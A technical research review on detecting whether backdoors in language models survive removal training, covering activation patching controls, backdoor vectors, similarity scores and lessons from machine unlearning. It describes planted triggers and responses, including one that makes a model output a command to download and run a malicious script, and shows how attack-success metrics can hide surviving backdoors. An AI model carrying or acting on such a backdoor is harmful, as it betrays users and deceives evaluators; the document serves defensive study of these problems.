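In their study of Gaperon, Kulumba and colleagues mostly made their comparison run by replacing the trigger's input vectors with noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend comparing runs on two real prompts instead. For a backdoor, these could be an ordinary prompt x and the same prompt with the trigger added, x'. Researchers store an activation from the run on one prompt, the donor, and insert it during the run on the other, the recipient.

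Researchers can score the patch as Kulumba and colleagues did, dividing the change it causes in the output measure by the difference in that measure between the donor and recipient runs. Here the output measure is the margin g, the attacker's logit minus the correct answer's logit.

Patching from a triggered run into an ordinary one tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give quite different results. If the output needs both A and B, restoring either one alone does nothing, while breaking either one stops the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, the results are reversed. A backdoor needs both its detector and its response pathway, so breaking components would normally be the better way to find them. But a purified model has no triggered behaviour left to break, which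 leaves only tests of sufficiency.

The scale also stops working in a purified model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its margin is −10 without the trigger and −9.6 with it. Because the gap is only 0.4, a patch that raises the margin from −10 to −9 scores 250%, even though the attacker's answer is still about 8,000 times less likely than the correct one. If the trigger lowered the margin slightly, the same patch would get a negative score.

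Even in a working backdoor, the score depends on the range. In Gaperon, the median logit difference between French and English was 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise, and −2.4 when they replaced it with common words. The range is therefore about 6.4 with noise and 7.9 with common words, so the same gain in logits raises the score about a quarter more with noise.

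For a purified model, the sensible range is that of the backdoored model it came from:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{recipient}}}{g_{\text{backdoored}}(x') - g_{\text{backdoored}}(x)}$$

S is the share of the original backdoor's effect that the patch restores. If the trigger used to move the margin from −10 to +10, the patch that scored 250% has an S of 5%. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly uses the gap between two models' outputs on the same prompt to define the effect that a patch should reproduce.

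### Patching from one model into another

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies a component's activation into the same component of a different model running on the same prompt. The paper's prompts state which object is in each of seven lettered boxes and then ask for the contents of one box. Llama 7B answered 66% correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly.

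Prakash and colleagues copied attention heads' outputs from the fine-tuned models into the original. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise the original's performance to the fine-tuned models' level, and copying those of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped. The original could use these activations, which might not have been possible if fine-tuning had moved the information into entirely different directions.

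A purified model is usually a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored one, so their activations may well be compatible too. This is less certain than for the arithmetic models, because removal training directly opposes the signal researchers want to copy.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the KV cache, which holds the information that later tokens read from earlier ones, between three base models and versions of them fine-tuned on 12 tasks. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model was generally enough to make it answer in German or refuse harmless requests. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's cache mostly stopped these behaviours. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly didn't transfer.

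Planted refusals and language switches resemble the behaviours that transferred, so their signal may be in how the model processes the prompt, where patching can reach it, and not only in how it generates the answer. However, the fine-tuned models relied less on their cache when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights, so the result may not hold for every backdoor.

The choice of token positions to patch also matters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied how post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. Yet from the middle of the network onwards, patching activations at the positions after the text transferred the change between the base and assistant versions, while patching those at the text itself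 did not. Removal training could similarly change what later tokens take from the trigger while leaving the activations at the trigger's own tokens almost unchanged. Researchers should therefore patch the trigger tokens, the rest of the prompt and the last position separately.

### Testing each half of the backdoor

In the tests below, each patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last token position of one layer. The recipient prompt has no trigger, so any triggered behaviour must come from the patch.

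| Test | Donor | Recipient | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector test | Purified model, with trigger | Backdoored model | The purified model still produces a signal that the original pathway responds to |
| Pathway test | Backdoored model, with trigger | Purified model | The purified model's later layers can still produce the behaviour |
| Ceiling | Backdoored model, with trigger | Backdoored model | This layer and position carry the signal |
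| Clean detector control | Never-poisoned model, with trigger | Backdoored model | Ordinary processing of the trigger's tokens is enough |
| Clean pathway control | Backdoored model, with trigger | Never-poisoned model | Any similar model would respond to this signal |
| Mismatch control | Purified model, no trigger | Backdoored model | Differences between the models move the output, regardless of the trigger |

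The two clean controls are essential because a never-poisoned model might do well on either test. Li and Kim argue that a clean model's attention can already recognise a trigger, and if they are right, such a model might do well on the detector test. The pathway test is unreliable in late layers, where the patched activation may already contain the answer. For example, a never-poisoned French and English model would probably write French if it received Gaperon's activations from the last layer.

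In the earlier two-weight example, w detects the trigger and v responds to it. The detector test combines the purified model's w with the backdoored model's v, so its score is the fraction of w that survived. The pathway test gives the fraction of v that survived. The model that started with w = 2 and v = 1 scores 87% on the detector test and 0% on the pathway test, and these scores are reversed for the model that started with w = 1 and v = 2. Patching therefore distinguishes the two models, even though both relearn the behaviour at the same initial rate.

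In a fuller example, also with invented numbers, the trigger moves a backdoored model's margin from −10 to +10, a range of 20. Researchers make four purified models from it, each with an attack success rate (ASR) of about zero and a margin of −10 on ordinary prompts. They patch at layer 16 of 32. The ceiling is 90%, the clean detector control scores 10% and the clean pathway control scores 15%.

| Purified model | Detector test: margin, score | Pathway test: margin, score | Where removal cut the backdoor |
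|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6, 80% | −9, 5% | Late, after layer 16 |
| B | −9, 5% | +7, 85% | Early, by layer 16 |
| C | +1, 55% | +2, 60% | Nowhere |
| D | −9, 5% | −9, 5% | Both early and late |

Model A still detects the trigger, but its later layers no longer respond. Model B has a dormant pathway. In model C, both halves of the pathway work at a little over half strength. If their effects multiply, the trigger keeps about a third of its original effect, which raises the margin from −10 to about −3.4. The attacker's answer would then be about 30 times less likely than the correct one, so the behaviour would rarely appear even though removal had disabled neither half completely.

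Model C might instead have a component that suppresses the response after reading the trigger from another position. An ordinary recipient prompt has no trigger, so the suppressor would stay inactive and the pathway test would give a high score. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with the trigger in the purified model's prompt. In the earlier example with a third weight that cancels the response, the pathway test scores 24% on an ordinary prompt and 3% on a triggered one.

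Patching at every layer would locate the cut more precisely. If there is only one cut, the detector test should succeed before it and fail after it, and the pathway test should do the reverse. But the detector test is certain to match the ceiling in layers that removal left unchanged, such as the first 11 in Kim and colleagues' method.

No published study appears to have run these tests on a purified language model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) comes fairly close by briefly retraining purified adapters to test whether they still contain a backdoor. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports removing a refusal backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B by cutting out a circuit that makes up 0.42% of the model, with little effect on general ability. It concludes from the model's recovered performance that the remaining model processes the trigger as ordinary tokens. But performance would look the same if the trigger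 detector were intact and had lost its connection to the refusal, and a detector test could distinguish the two cases.

### Head attribution and the backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues patched within backdoored models to find the attention heads that matter most. They averaged each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts, giving ā. They then ran the model on ordinary prompts, replaced one head's output a with ā, and measured how much more likely the planted response y' became:

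$$\text{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar a)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent corrects for the response's length |y'| in tokens. Finally, they summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of all heads, to make a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to one layer's activation at the last position should switch the behaviour on without the trigger, and subtracting it should switch the behaviour off.

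Their main claims are that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces ASR by more than 90% and that the vector can move ASR to nearly 100% or nearly 0%. The full results are more mixed. The vector columns give results for the best layer in each case.

| Model | Backdoor | Trigger alone | Trigger, 32 heads ablated | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Wrong news category | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
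| Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful answers | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Wrong news category | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Harmful answers | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

Ablating the heads cut ASR by more than 90% in only two of the six cases. The vector made from those heads worked better, and vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the chosen heads carry something specific. Adding the vector worked best in layers 3 and 5, and subtracting it worked best in layers 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27, which suggests that later layers must still convert the signal into a response.

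The method could easily miss parts of a backdoor. It ignores MLPs, where Li and Kim found that a backdoor can be stored many times over. Its score also uses probabilities, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The planted response is very unlikely on ordinary prompts, so a head that contributes modestly to it can score close to zero.

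Researchers could also test the pathway by taking the vector from the backdoored model and adding it to the purified one. It would be better to first subtract the same heads' average output on ordinary prompts. Otherwise the vector includes whatever those heads contribute on every prompt, which may disturb the purified model for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

An independent replication found that ASR overstated how well these interventions remove the refusal backdoor. Its ASR figures were broadly similar to the original ones on both models, but ASR includes only answers with the exact planted sentence. When the replication subtracted the vector at layer 20 of Llama 2, 69.5% of the answers were the same refusal with slightly different wording, so they all counted as successful removals.

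The replication therefore used another language model to grade each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. It then measured the share of good answers after the intervention against the share expected from a model without the problem. On Llama 2, 30% of answers were good, compared with an expected 66%.

| Intervention | Model | Success by ASR | Success by share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
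| Vector subtracted | Llama 2 7B Chat | 95% | 46% |
| Vector subtracted | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75% | 28% |
| Heads ablated | Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 1% |

The best layer for subtracting the vector from Llama 2 also changed, from layer 20 to layer 11. Ablating more heads made both models worse on prompts without the trigger as well.

An answer can score badly on the new measure either because the backdoor is still active or because the intervention has damaged the model, so 46% probably underestimates how often the vector stops the backdoor. The replication also covers only the refusal backdoor, where rewording is easy. A wrong news category leaves much less room for this error. But for refusals, the reworded answers are good evidence that the backdoor was still working when ASR was near zero. Patching experiments on such backdoors should measure the probability of refusing in any wording,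 not only the probability of one sentence.

### How patching can mislead

A purified model's activations differ from the backdoored model's in many ways that have nothing to do with the trigger. Replacing the whole activation copies all of these differences. One remedy is to copy only the change that the trigger makes in the donor:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}}(x) + \big[h_{\text{donor}}(x') - h_{\text{donor}}(x)\big]$$

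This cancels any constant shift between the models. But if removal training has moved the trigger signal to a different direction, the detector test would still fail even though the purified model detects the trigger. Fitting a new probe on the purified model could reveal this. Researchers could also train a function to translate one model's activations into the other's, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that a flexible enough function can match any network to any algorithm, so a positive result after translation might come from the function itself.

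Patched activations can also be unlike anything the recipient model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many kinds of intervention. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns of the same problem, especially when researchers replace an activation with zeros. Mixing two models adds to the risk. Loos and Eberle took models fine-tuned to convert sentences into structured commands and had them use the base model's cache throughout generation. Between 17% and 41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition.

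A patch that breaks the model can look successful. If a patch damages a purified model so badly that it assigns nearly equal logits to every token, the margin moves from −10 to about 0. That is halfway to the backdoored model's margin, so S is 50%. Model C's scores of 55% and 60% would be suspicious for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits or log probabilities as well as their difference. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt, counts a changed answer only if the two possible answers together have a probability of at least 0.30. For a backdoor, researchers should check that the planted response itself becomes more likely and that the output is coherent.

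*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the metric and the method of corrupting a prompt can change which components seem important. A result that holds across several metrics and corruption methods is therefore much stronger than one that depends on a single choice.

Backup components cause errors in the other direction. When researchers disable an attention head, another head sometimes compensates for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look fairly unimportant. A backdoor stored in many MLPs causes the same problem, so it is better to patch the whole residual stream first and then smaller parts.

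Copying a change along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway that the trigger itself would not reach, as the earlier example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed. This is a particular risk in purified models, because removal may have left such a pathway behind. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole activation helps but isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that even the direction the original researchers considered genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. It also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

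## Where a purified model differs from the backdoored one

Patching could show which half of a backdoor survives removal, but it needs many controls. Researchers can also compare the purified and backdoored models directly to find which layers differ. If removal mostly changes the later layers, a trigger detector in the early layers, like Gaperon's, could survive almost unchanged.

One reason to expect this is that Kim and colleagues' projection skips the early layers by design. Ordinary fine-tuning may also change those layers less, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which it mostly affected a network's top layers. But those studies were not about removing backdoors, and comparing weights can give very different results from comparing activations.

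If removal changes only the weights of layer 5, the activations differ from layer 5 through to the output, because every later layer depends on layer 5's output. If removal changes only layer 28, the earlier layers compute exactly what they did in the backdoored model. Large differences in late activations are therefore weak evidence that removal changed the late weights. Almost any successful removal would produce them, because the model is computing a different answer.

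### Scoring what remains in image classifiers

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposes the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which measures how much of a backdoor remains inside an image classifier. It uses a backdoored model A, the defended model D made from it, and a clean model C trained on unpoisoned data.

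In each layer of A, they find the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, and they take the neurons at the same positions in D and C. They then run all three models on images with the trigger and compare these neurons' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its usual linear form, CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where X and Y hold the two models' activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the images in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

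Let S be the CKA between two models at layer ℓ. The coefficient rescales the similarity between D and A and averages it over all N layers:

$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(\ell)}_{D,A}-S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}{1-S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. If the defended model's similarity to A at some layer is 0.9 and the clean model's is 0.5, that layer contributes 0.8.

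Zhu, Liang and Wu applied six defences to classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. The two most effective defences cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to about 2%, yet the coefficient stayed well above that of a clean model. The coefficient was especially high for FST, a defence that replaces the classifier's final layers with freshly initialised ones, and lower for three defences whose training resembles adversarial training. FST seems to remove the backdoor near the output and leave much of the earlier processing unchanged.

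The coefficient reflects whether two models respond alike to the differences between triggered images, so it is less direct evidence about trigger detectors than its name suggests. Every image in the comparison contains the trigger, and CKA subtracts the average activation over those images, so a neuron that activates equally for all of them contributes nothing.

The clean baseline also favours high scores for the defended model. Neuron 17 of a separately trained classifier need not correspond to neuron 17 of the backdoored one, but a defended model inherits its neurons from the backdoored model, so it may score high partly because it is a lightly retrained copy. The published score is an average over layers, so it can't show where in the network the similarity remains, although the per-layer terms could.

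Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use low values of the coefficient as evidence that their defence, BI-BAU, really removes backdoors from image classifiers. BI-BAU searches for small changes to an image that make the backdoored model give the attacker's answer, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. The coefficient averages 0.11 for BI-BAU over seven attacks, and between 0.44 and 0.65 for four other defences.

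These values are on a different scale from the 2024 ones. The original coefficient can be negative, so Zhu, Wei and colleagues pass it through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. With that formula, a clean model scores 0.5 instead of 0, and no model can score above 0.73. Two of their values, 0.83 and 0.85, exceed that limit, so their calculation must include further scaling.

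They interpret values near 0 as a sign that the purified model resembles the clean one. Under the formula as stated, a value far below 0.5 means the purified model resembles the backdoored model less than the clean model does. Removing the backdoor could cause that, but so could general disruption of the neurons involved.

Their own results give another reason for caution, because the coefficient did not distinguish a defence that was easy to undo from one that was not. It averaged 0.12 for a defence called SAU, almost the same as for BI-BAU. Yet after brief retraining on data with a few poisoned images, the attack success rate on the same seven attacks averaged about 80% for SAU and 10% for BI-BAU.

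### Comparing one removal with another

Bouger and colleagues removed eight backdoors from language models one at a time, in 20 training steps each, and compared the removals. Two of the backdoors switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two produce a fixed sentence, and two force upper or lower case.

They then measured how far each removal run i had moved the output of every component c, meaning each attention head and MLP, at the last token of the prompt:

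$$\bar d_i^{(c)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \delta\big(h_0^{(c)}(x),\, h_i^{(c)}(x)\big)$$

Here h₀ is the component's output in the backdoored model, hᵢ its output after removal, and D a set of prompts. The distance δ is usually the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To compare runs i and j, they add up the differences between these distances over all components:

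$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(D) = \sum_c \Big|\bar d_i^{(c)}(D) - \bar d_j^{(c)}(D)\Big|$$

The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) measures how differently a removal run and a reference run j shift the activations of the model's components on a set of prompts D. For the French backdoor, for example, D contains prompts that end in the French trigger, and j is the run that removed that backdoor. If a run aimed at another trigger has a low CASD, it shifted the components about as much as run j did on those prompts.

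In Llama 3.1 8B, the runs that suppressed the French backdoor as a side effect ended with a CASD below 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed higher. The relationship looks more like a threshold than a line, because ASR remains high while CASD falls, then drops sharply. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities put the data in the same order, was high between CASD and remaining ASR in the Llama and Qwen models. It was lower in Gaperon, whose developers had planted the language switches during pretraining.

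| Model | Correlation, cosine distance | Correlation, straight-line distance | Range across backdoors, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.875 | 0.869 | −0.032 to 0.955 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.819 to 0.984 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.065 to 0.968 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.737 to 0.975 |
| Gaperon 1B | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.348 to 0.868 |
| Gaperon 8B | 0.721 | 0.640 | 0.371 to 0.879 |

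Both values near zero come from the lower-case backdoor, which those models had barely learned. The choice of distance matters more than Bouger and colleagues suggest, at least for Qwen3 8B.

These correlations are partly built in. Before a run starts, nothing has shifted, so CASD equals the total size of the reference shift. CASD and ASR both tend to fall as training proceeds. The points also come from successive steps of the same runs, so they are far from independent.

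A second problem with reading CASD as an explanation is that a low value could result from suppressing the backdoor rather than cause the suppression. At the last token of a triggered prompt, a backdoored model is about to give the planted response, so any run that stops the response will change the components that were preparing it, much as the reference run did. CASD also ignores direction, so two runs that move a head's output equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

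CASD does not help to locate the changes either, because it sums over all components. The appendices break the results down by backdoor and type of distance, not by layer. The sum is made up of a shift for each head and MLP, so a layer-by-layer version would need little extra work. It would still need the never-poisoned Llama or Qwen model as a baseline, to show whether removal restored the components' original behaviour or gave them a new one.

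In a smaller experiment, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, even though the two triggers look nothing alike. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The first result is some evidence that removal can change processing that different triggers share, rather than only teaching the model to ignore sequences of three rare words.

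### Editing one third of the network at a time

The most direct test of layers is in Fu and Gao's *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They poisoned low-rank adapters for several models and did most of their analysis on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. They trained its adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical requests and 50 that ended in a trigger, a code comment containing "cf_debug_mode". The planted response was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script.

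The adapter adds a matrix BA to the weights of 168 modules, seven in each layer. Setting B to zero eliminates the backdoor, so the poisoned training left the whole backdoor in the adapter. To find what to remove, Fu and Gao took 12 requests and added each of six suffixes to them. For every module they computed the change in the adapter's output,

$$\delta(x, t) = BA\big[z(x \oplus t) - z(x)\big]$$

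where z is the module's average input over the tokens, x a request, and x ⊕ t the same request with suffix t. This gives 72 difference vectors per module. After subtracting their mean, they took the direction u along which the vectors vary most and projected it out:

$$B' = (I - \alpha\, u u^\top)B$$

With α = 1, the adapter can no longer write along u in that module. Applying this to every module reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0%. The 60.4% is an average over 20 suffixes, including the real trigger and many near misses. Before the edit, the backdoor worked every time on the exact trigger.

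Each module needs its own direction. Using one shared direction for all modules with the same output size reduced the attack success rate only to 24.2%, because the directions in different modules are nearly unrelated. In one other model, Spark-X2.6-4B, editing each module separately also failed, apparently because the adapter had spread the backdoor over all eight of its internal channels.

Fu and Gao tested layers by applying the projection to only part of the network. A full projection changes some parts more than others, so they also reduced α until every edit was the same size, 21.48% of the norm of all the B matrices together.

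| Modules edited | Size of full edit | ASR after full edit | ASR at equal edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| All layers | 58.7% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Early (0–7) | 25.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Middle (8–15) | 32.9% | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| Late (16–23) | 41.2% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| MLPs in all layers | 54.6% | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| Attention in all layers | 21.5% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The second column shows where this method changes the model when it edits the whole network. By squared size, about 19% of the edit is in the early layers, 31% in the middle layers and 49% in the late layers. For this method and model, removal leans towards the later layers, but about half of the edit is outside them. The projection can only shrink what the adapter already contains, so this distribution may simply reflect where the poisoned training made the adapter largest.

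The late edit also works best. A full projection in layers 16 to 23 alone brings ASR to zero and leaves layers 0 to 15 unchanged, along with whatever they encode about the trigger. The model therefore passes the usual test for backdoor removal with two thirds of its layers unedited.

Editing the early layers raised ASR instead of lowering it. Partial edits to the early or middle layers also raised the rate at which the model produced the malicious command without any trigger, from 8.3% to 66.7%. Fu and Gao suggest that such edits disrupt general processing and leave the model to fall back on the text it memorised. They support this with a bound showing that later layers can amplify an early change, but the bound concerns only the size of the change and does not predict whether ASR will rise or fall. Another possibility is that the early part of the adapter helps the model tell triggered prompts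 from ordinary ones, so damaging it would make the malicious response less selective without preventing it.

Some of the differences in the table are unreliable. Each ASR comes from 240 queries, which would give a standard error of about 3 points at 60% if the queries were independent. They are not, because they combine only 12 requests with 20 suffixes, and Fu and Gao used the same 12 requests to estimate the directions. The rise from 60.4% to 66.7% for the middle layers could be chance, but the gap between 12.5% for late layers and 70.8% for early ones is too large for that. All the figures also come from one adapter on a very small model.

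The success of the late edit shows where one kind of edit is effective, not where other removal methods change the model. An edit next to the output can block the planted tokens directly, so a researcher looking for the most efficient place to intervene may well settle on the late layers. Fine-tuning instead changes every weight that receives a gradient, by an amount that depends on the gradient, the optimiser and the learning rate. Li and Kim's finding that Llama's MLPs store the backdoor many times over would suggest that these changes occur throughout the network.

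Two edits that change B by the same amount can also alter activations very differently, depending on the signal that A sends into each module. The direction u is not specific to the trigger. Fu and Gao obtained nearly the same directions, and the same ASR of 0%, when they used polite phrases such as "thank you" as the suffixes. Applying the method to a harmless adapter that had taught the model to answer briefly roughly doubled the average answer length. The method seems to remove the adapter's strongest output direction, whatever that direction contributes. Fu and Gao also report that the backdoor returned quickly when they retrained the purified models.

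### Comparing models without a clean reference

A never-poisoned model would make all of these comparisons easier to interpret, but defenders seldom have one. For a suspicious adapter, they have the base model, but it lacks the adapter's useful training as well as any backdoor the adapter added.

Differences between two related models' activations can reveal what one of them was fine-tuned on. Minder and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had trained 20 of them on false facts, for example about baking, and other researchers had trained the rest, some on risky financial advice. For each model, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the differences. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations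 made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only talk to the models.

This can help researchers study purified models, but it can also mislead them. Removal by fine-tuning may leave the same kind of trace, a shift that appears on every prompt and reflects the removal data. Researchers who subtract a backdoored model's activations from a purified model's on triggered prompts may mistake that trace for a change in how the model processes the trigger. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

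Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how much of the trigger's own effect remains at each layer. Let x' be prompt x with the trigger added, and let a bar denote an average over prompts:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\big\|\overline{h^{\text{purified}}_\ell(x') - h^{\text{purified}}_\ell(x)}\big\|}{\big\|\overline{h^{\text{backdoored}}_\ell(x') - h^{\text{backdoored}}_\ell(x)}\big\|}$$

If removal causes the same shift on every prompt, that shift cancels out in the numerator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers calculate this ratio for a 32-layer model, then recalculate it with a never-poisoned model in place of the purified one.

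| Layer | Purified model | Never-poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At layer 12, the trigger still moves the purified model's activations almost as far as it did before removal, and much further than it moves the never-poisoned model's. By layer 28, the purified and never-poisoned models respond alike, which would support the claim that removal acts in the late layers. The comparison is less useful at layer 4, because the trigger's tokens alone account for most of the effect. The ratio of shift sizes would also miss a change of direction, so researchers would need a probe or a patching test to check that the surviving signal is the original one.

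A ratio of 0.92 would be hard to interpret without the second column, so a substitute is worth building. Fu and Gao made one for a stronger version of their defence by training a fresh adapter on 100 clean examples, which took about 69 seconds. A substitute can also come from matching activations, as in neural attention distillation, one of the defences that Zhu, Liang and Wu tested on image classifiers. This method fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then trains the backdoored model to match the copy's intermediate activations.

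A fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model is a poor baseline for checking whether a purified model still detects the trigger. Clean fine-tuning may leave the trigger detector intact in the copy, which would make the purified model look normal by comparison. A better reference would be a related model with no known backdoor, trained to match the backdoored model's activations on ordinary text. It would share much of the backdoored model's normal processing, and this training would not teach it the trigger. But its response to the trigger would depend partly on the starting model, so researchers would need several such references to know how much variation to expect.

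## What machine unlearning leaves behind

Comparing a purified model with the backdoored one can show how much removal changed each layer, but a layer can change a lot without losing the information that matters. Research on machine unlearning has tested more directly whether information remains. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge, such as someone's private details, and keeps the rest. It raises the same question as backdoor removal, because a model can stop giving an answer that its activations and weights still contain. The models in these studies had no backdoors, so the results apply to purified models only by analogy.

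Developers divide the data into a forget set D_f and a retain set D_r, and look for weights θ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

where λ sets how much weight to put on keeping other knowledge. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forget loss falls as the model's errors on the forget set rise. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether their loss scores the model's text, its output probabilities or its hidden activations. A model that still holds a fact but never states it can satisfy any loss that scores only text or output probabilities.

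### Reading deleted answers from the middle layers

Editing a fact out of a model can leave the answer readable in its middle layers. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, deleted single facts from GPT-J, an open language model, by changing the weights of one early MLP until the model answered the question with a meaningless word. They then used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into logits. This ranks words as if the model had to answer at that layer.

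From these rankings they drew 20 candidate words per question, for example those whose probability rose or fell most between one layer and the next. The deleted answer was among the candidates for 38% of 587 facts, and for 18% when they drew only one candidate. Rephrasing the question, which needs no access to the activations, recovered 29% of the answers. With another editing method and another set of facts, the lens recovered 89%. Some of these successes may be good guesses, since a model that never learned which country a town is in could still rank the right one among 20 likely countries.

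Patil and colleagues also tried a defence that makes the word rankings in the middle layers as uninformative as possible. It cut the lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrased questions still recovered the answer 28% of the time, so the answer was still in the model. A backdoor defence that penalises the trigger's signal at one layer could likewise make a probe there fail while the model still detects the trigger.

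Probes can also miss knowledge that an unlearned model still has, although a false positive is the more likely error when probing for triggers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, which pushes hidden activations towards a random vector, even though some prompts still get those models to reveal the knowledge.

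The logit lens probably wouldn't help much in finding a trigger detector, because it reads information that already resembles an upcoming word, and the signal in Gaperon's middle layers doesn't look like French.

### Which weights unlearning changes

Researchers often treat each MLP as a store of value vectors v_i, which are fixed weights. For every input, the MLP computes a coefficient m_i for each vector and adds Σ m_i v_i to the residual stream. A model could therefore stop outputting a fact either because training changed the vectors that encode it or because the model no longer activates them.

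Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors that encode particular concepts and checked them after unlearning in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Deleting the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models harder to trick into revealing it. This shows that the models depended on the vectors, so finding them nearly unchanged after unlearning is evidence that the knowledge was still there.

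In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) investigated which changes were responsible for the apparent forgetting. They used two fine-tuning methods to unlearn ten well-known concepts from Llama 2 7B Chat and ten from OLMo 7B. They then restored parts of the original model in windows of five layers and scored the result from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (the original logits). Scores stayed below 0.001 everywhere when they restored the value vectors. Scores reached at least 0.8 when they restored the MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers, and peaked above 0.9 when they restored coefficients and attention outputs together.

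The low score for value vectors is good evidence that changes to them did not cause the forgetting. The high score for late coefficients is less informative, because these coefficients come from a model that is about to give the answer, and copying them in just before the output largely restores the answer.

Kim and colleagues' backdoor projection edits the matrices that contain these value vectors, so it changes weights that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged, but only in the layers it covers.

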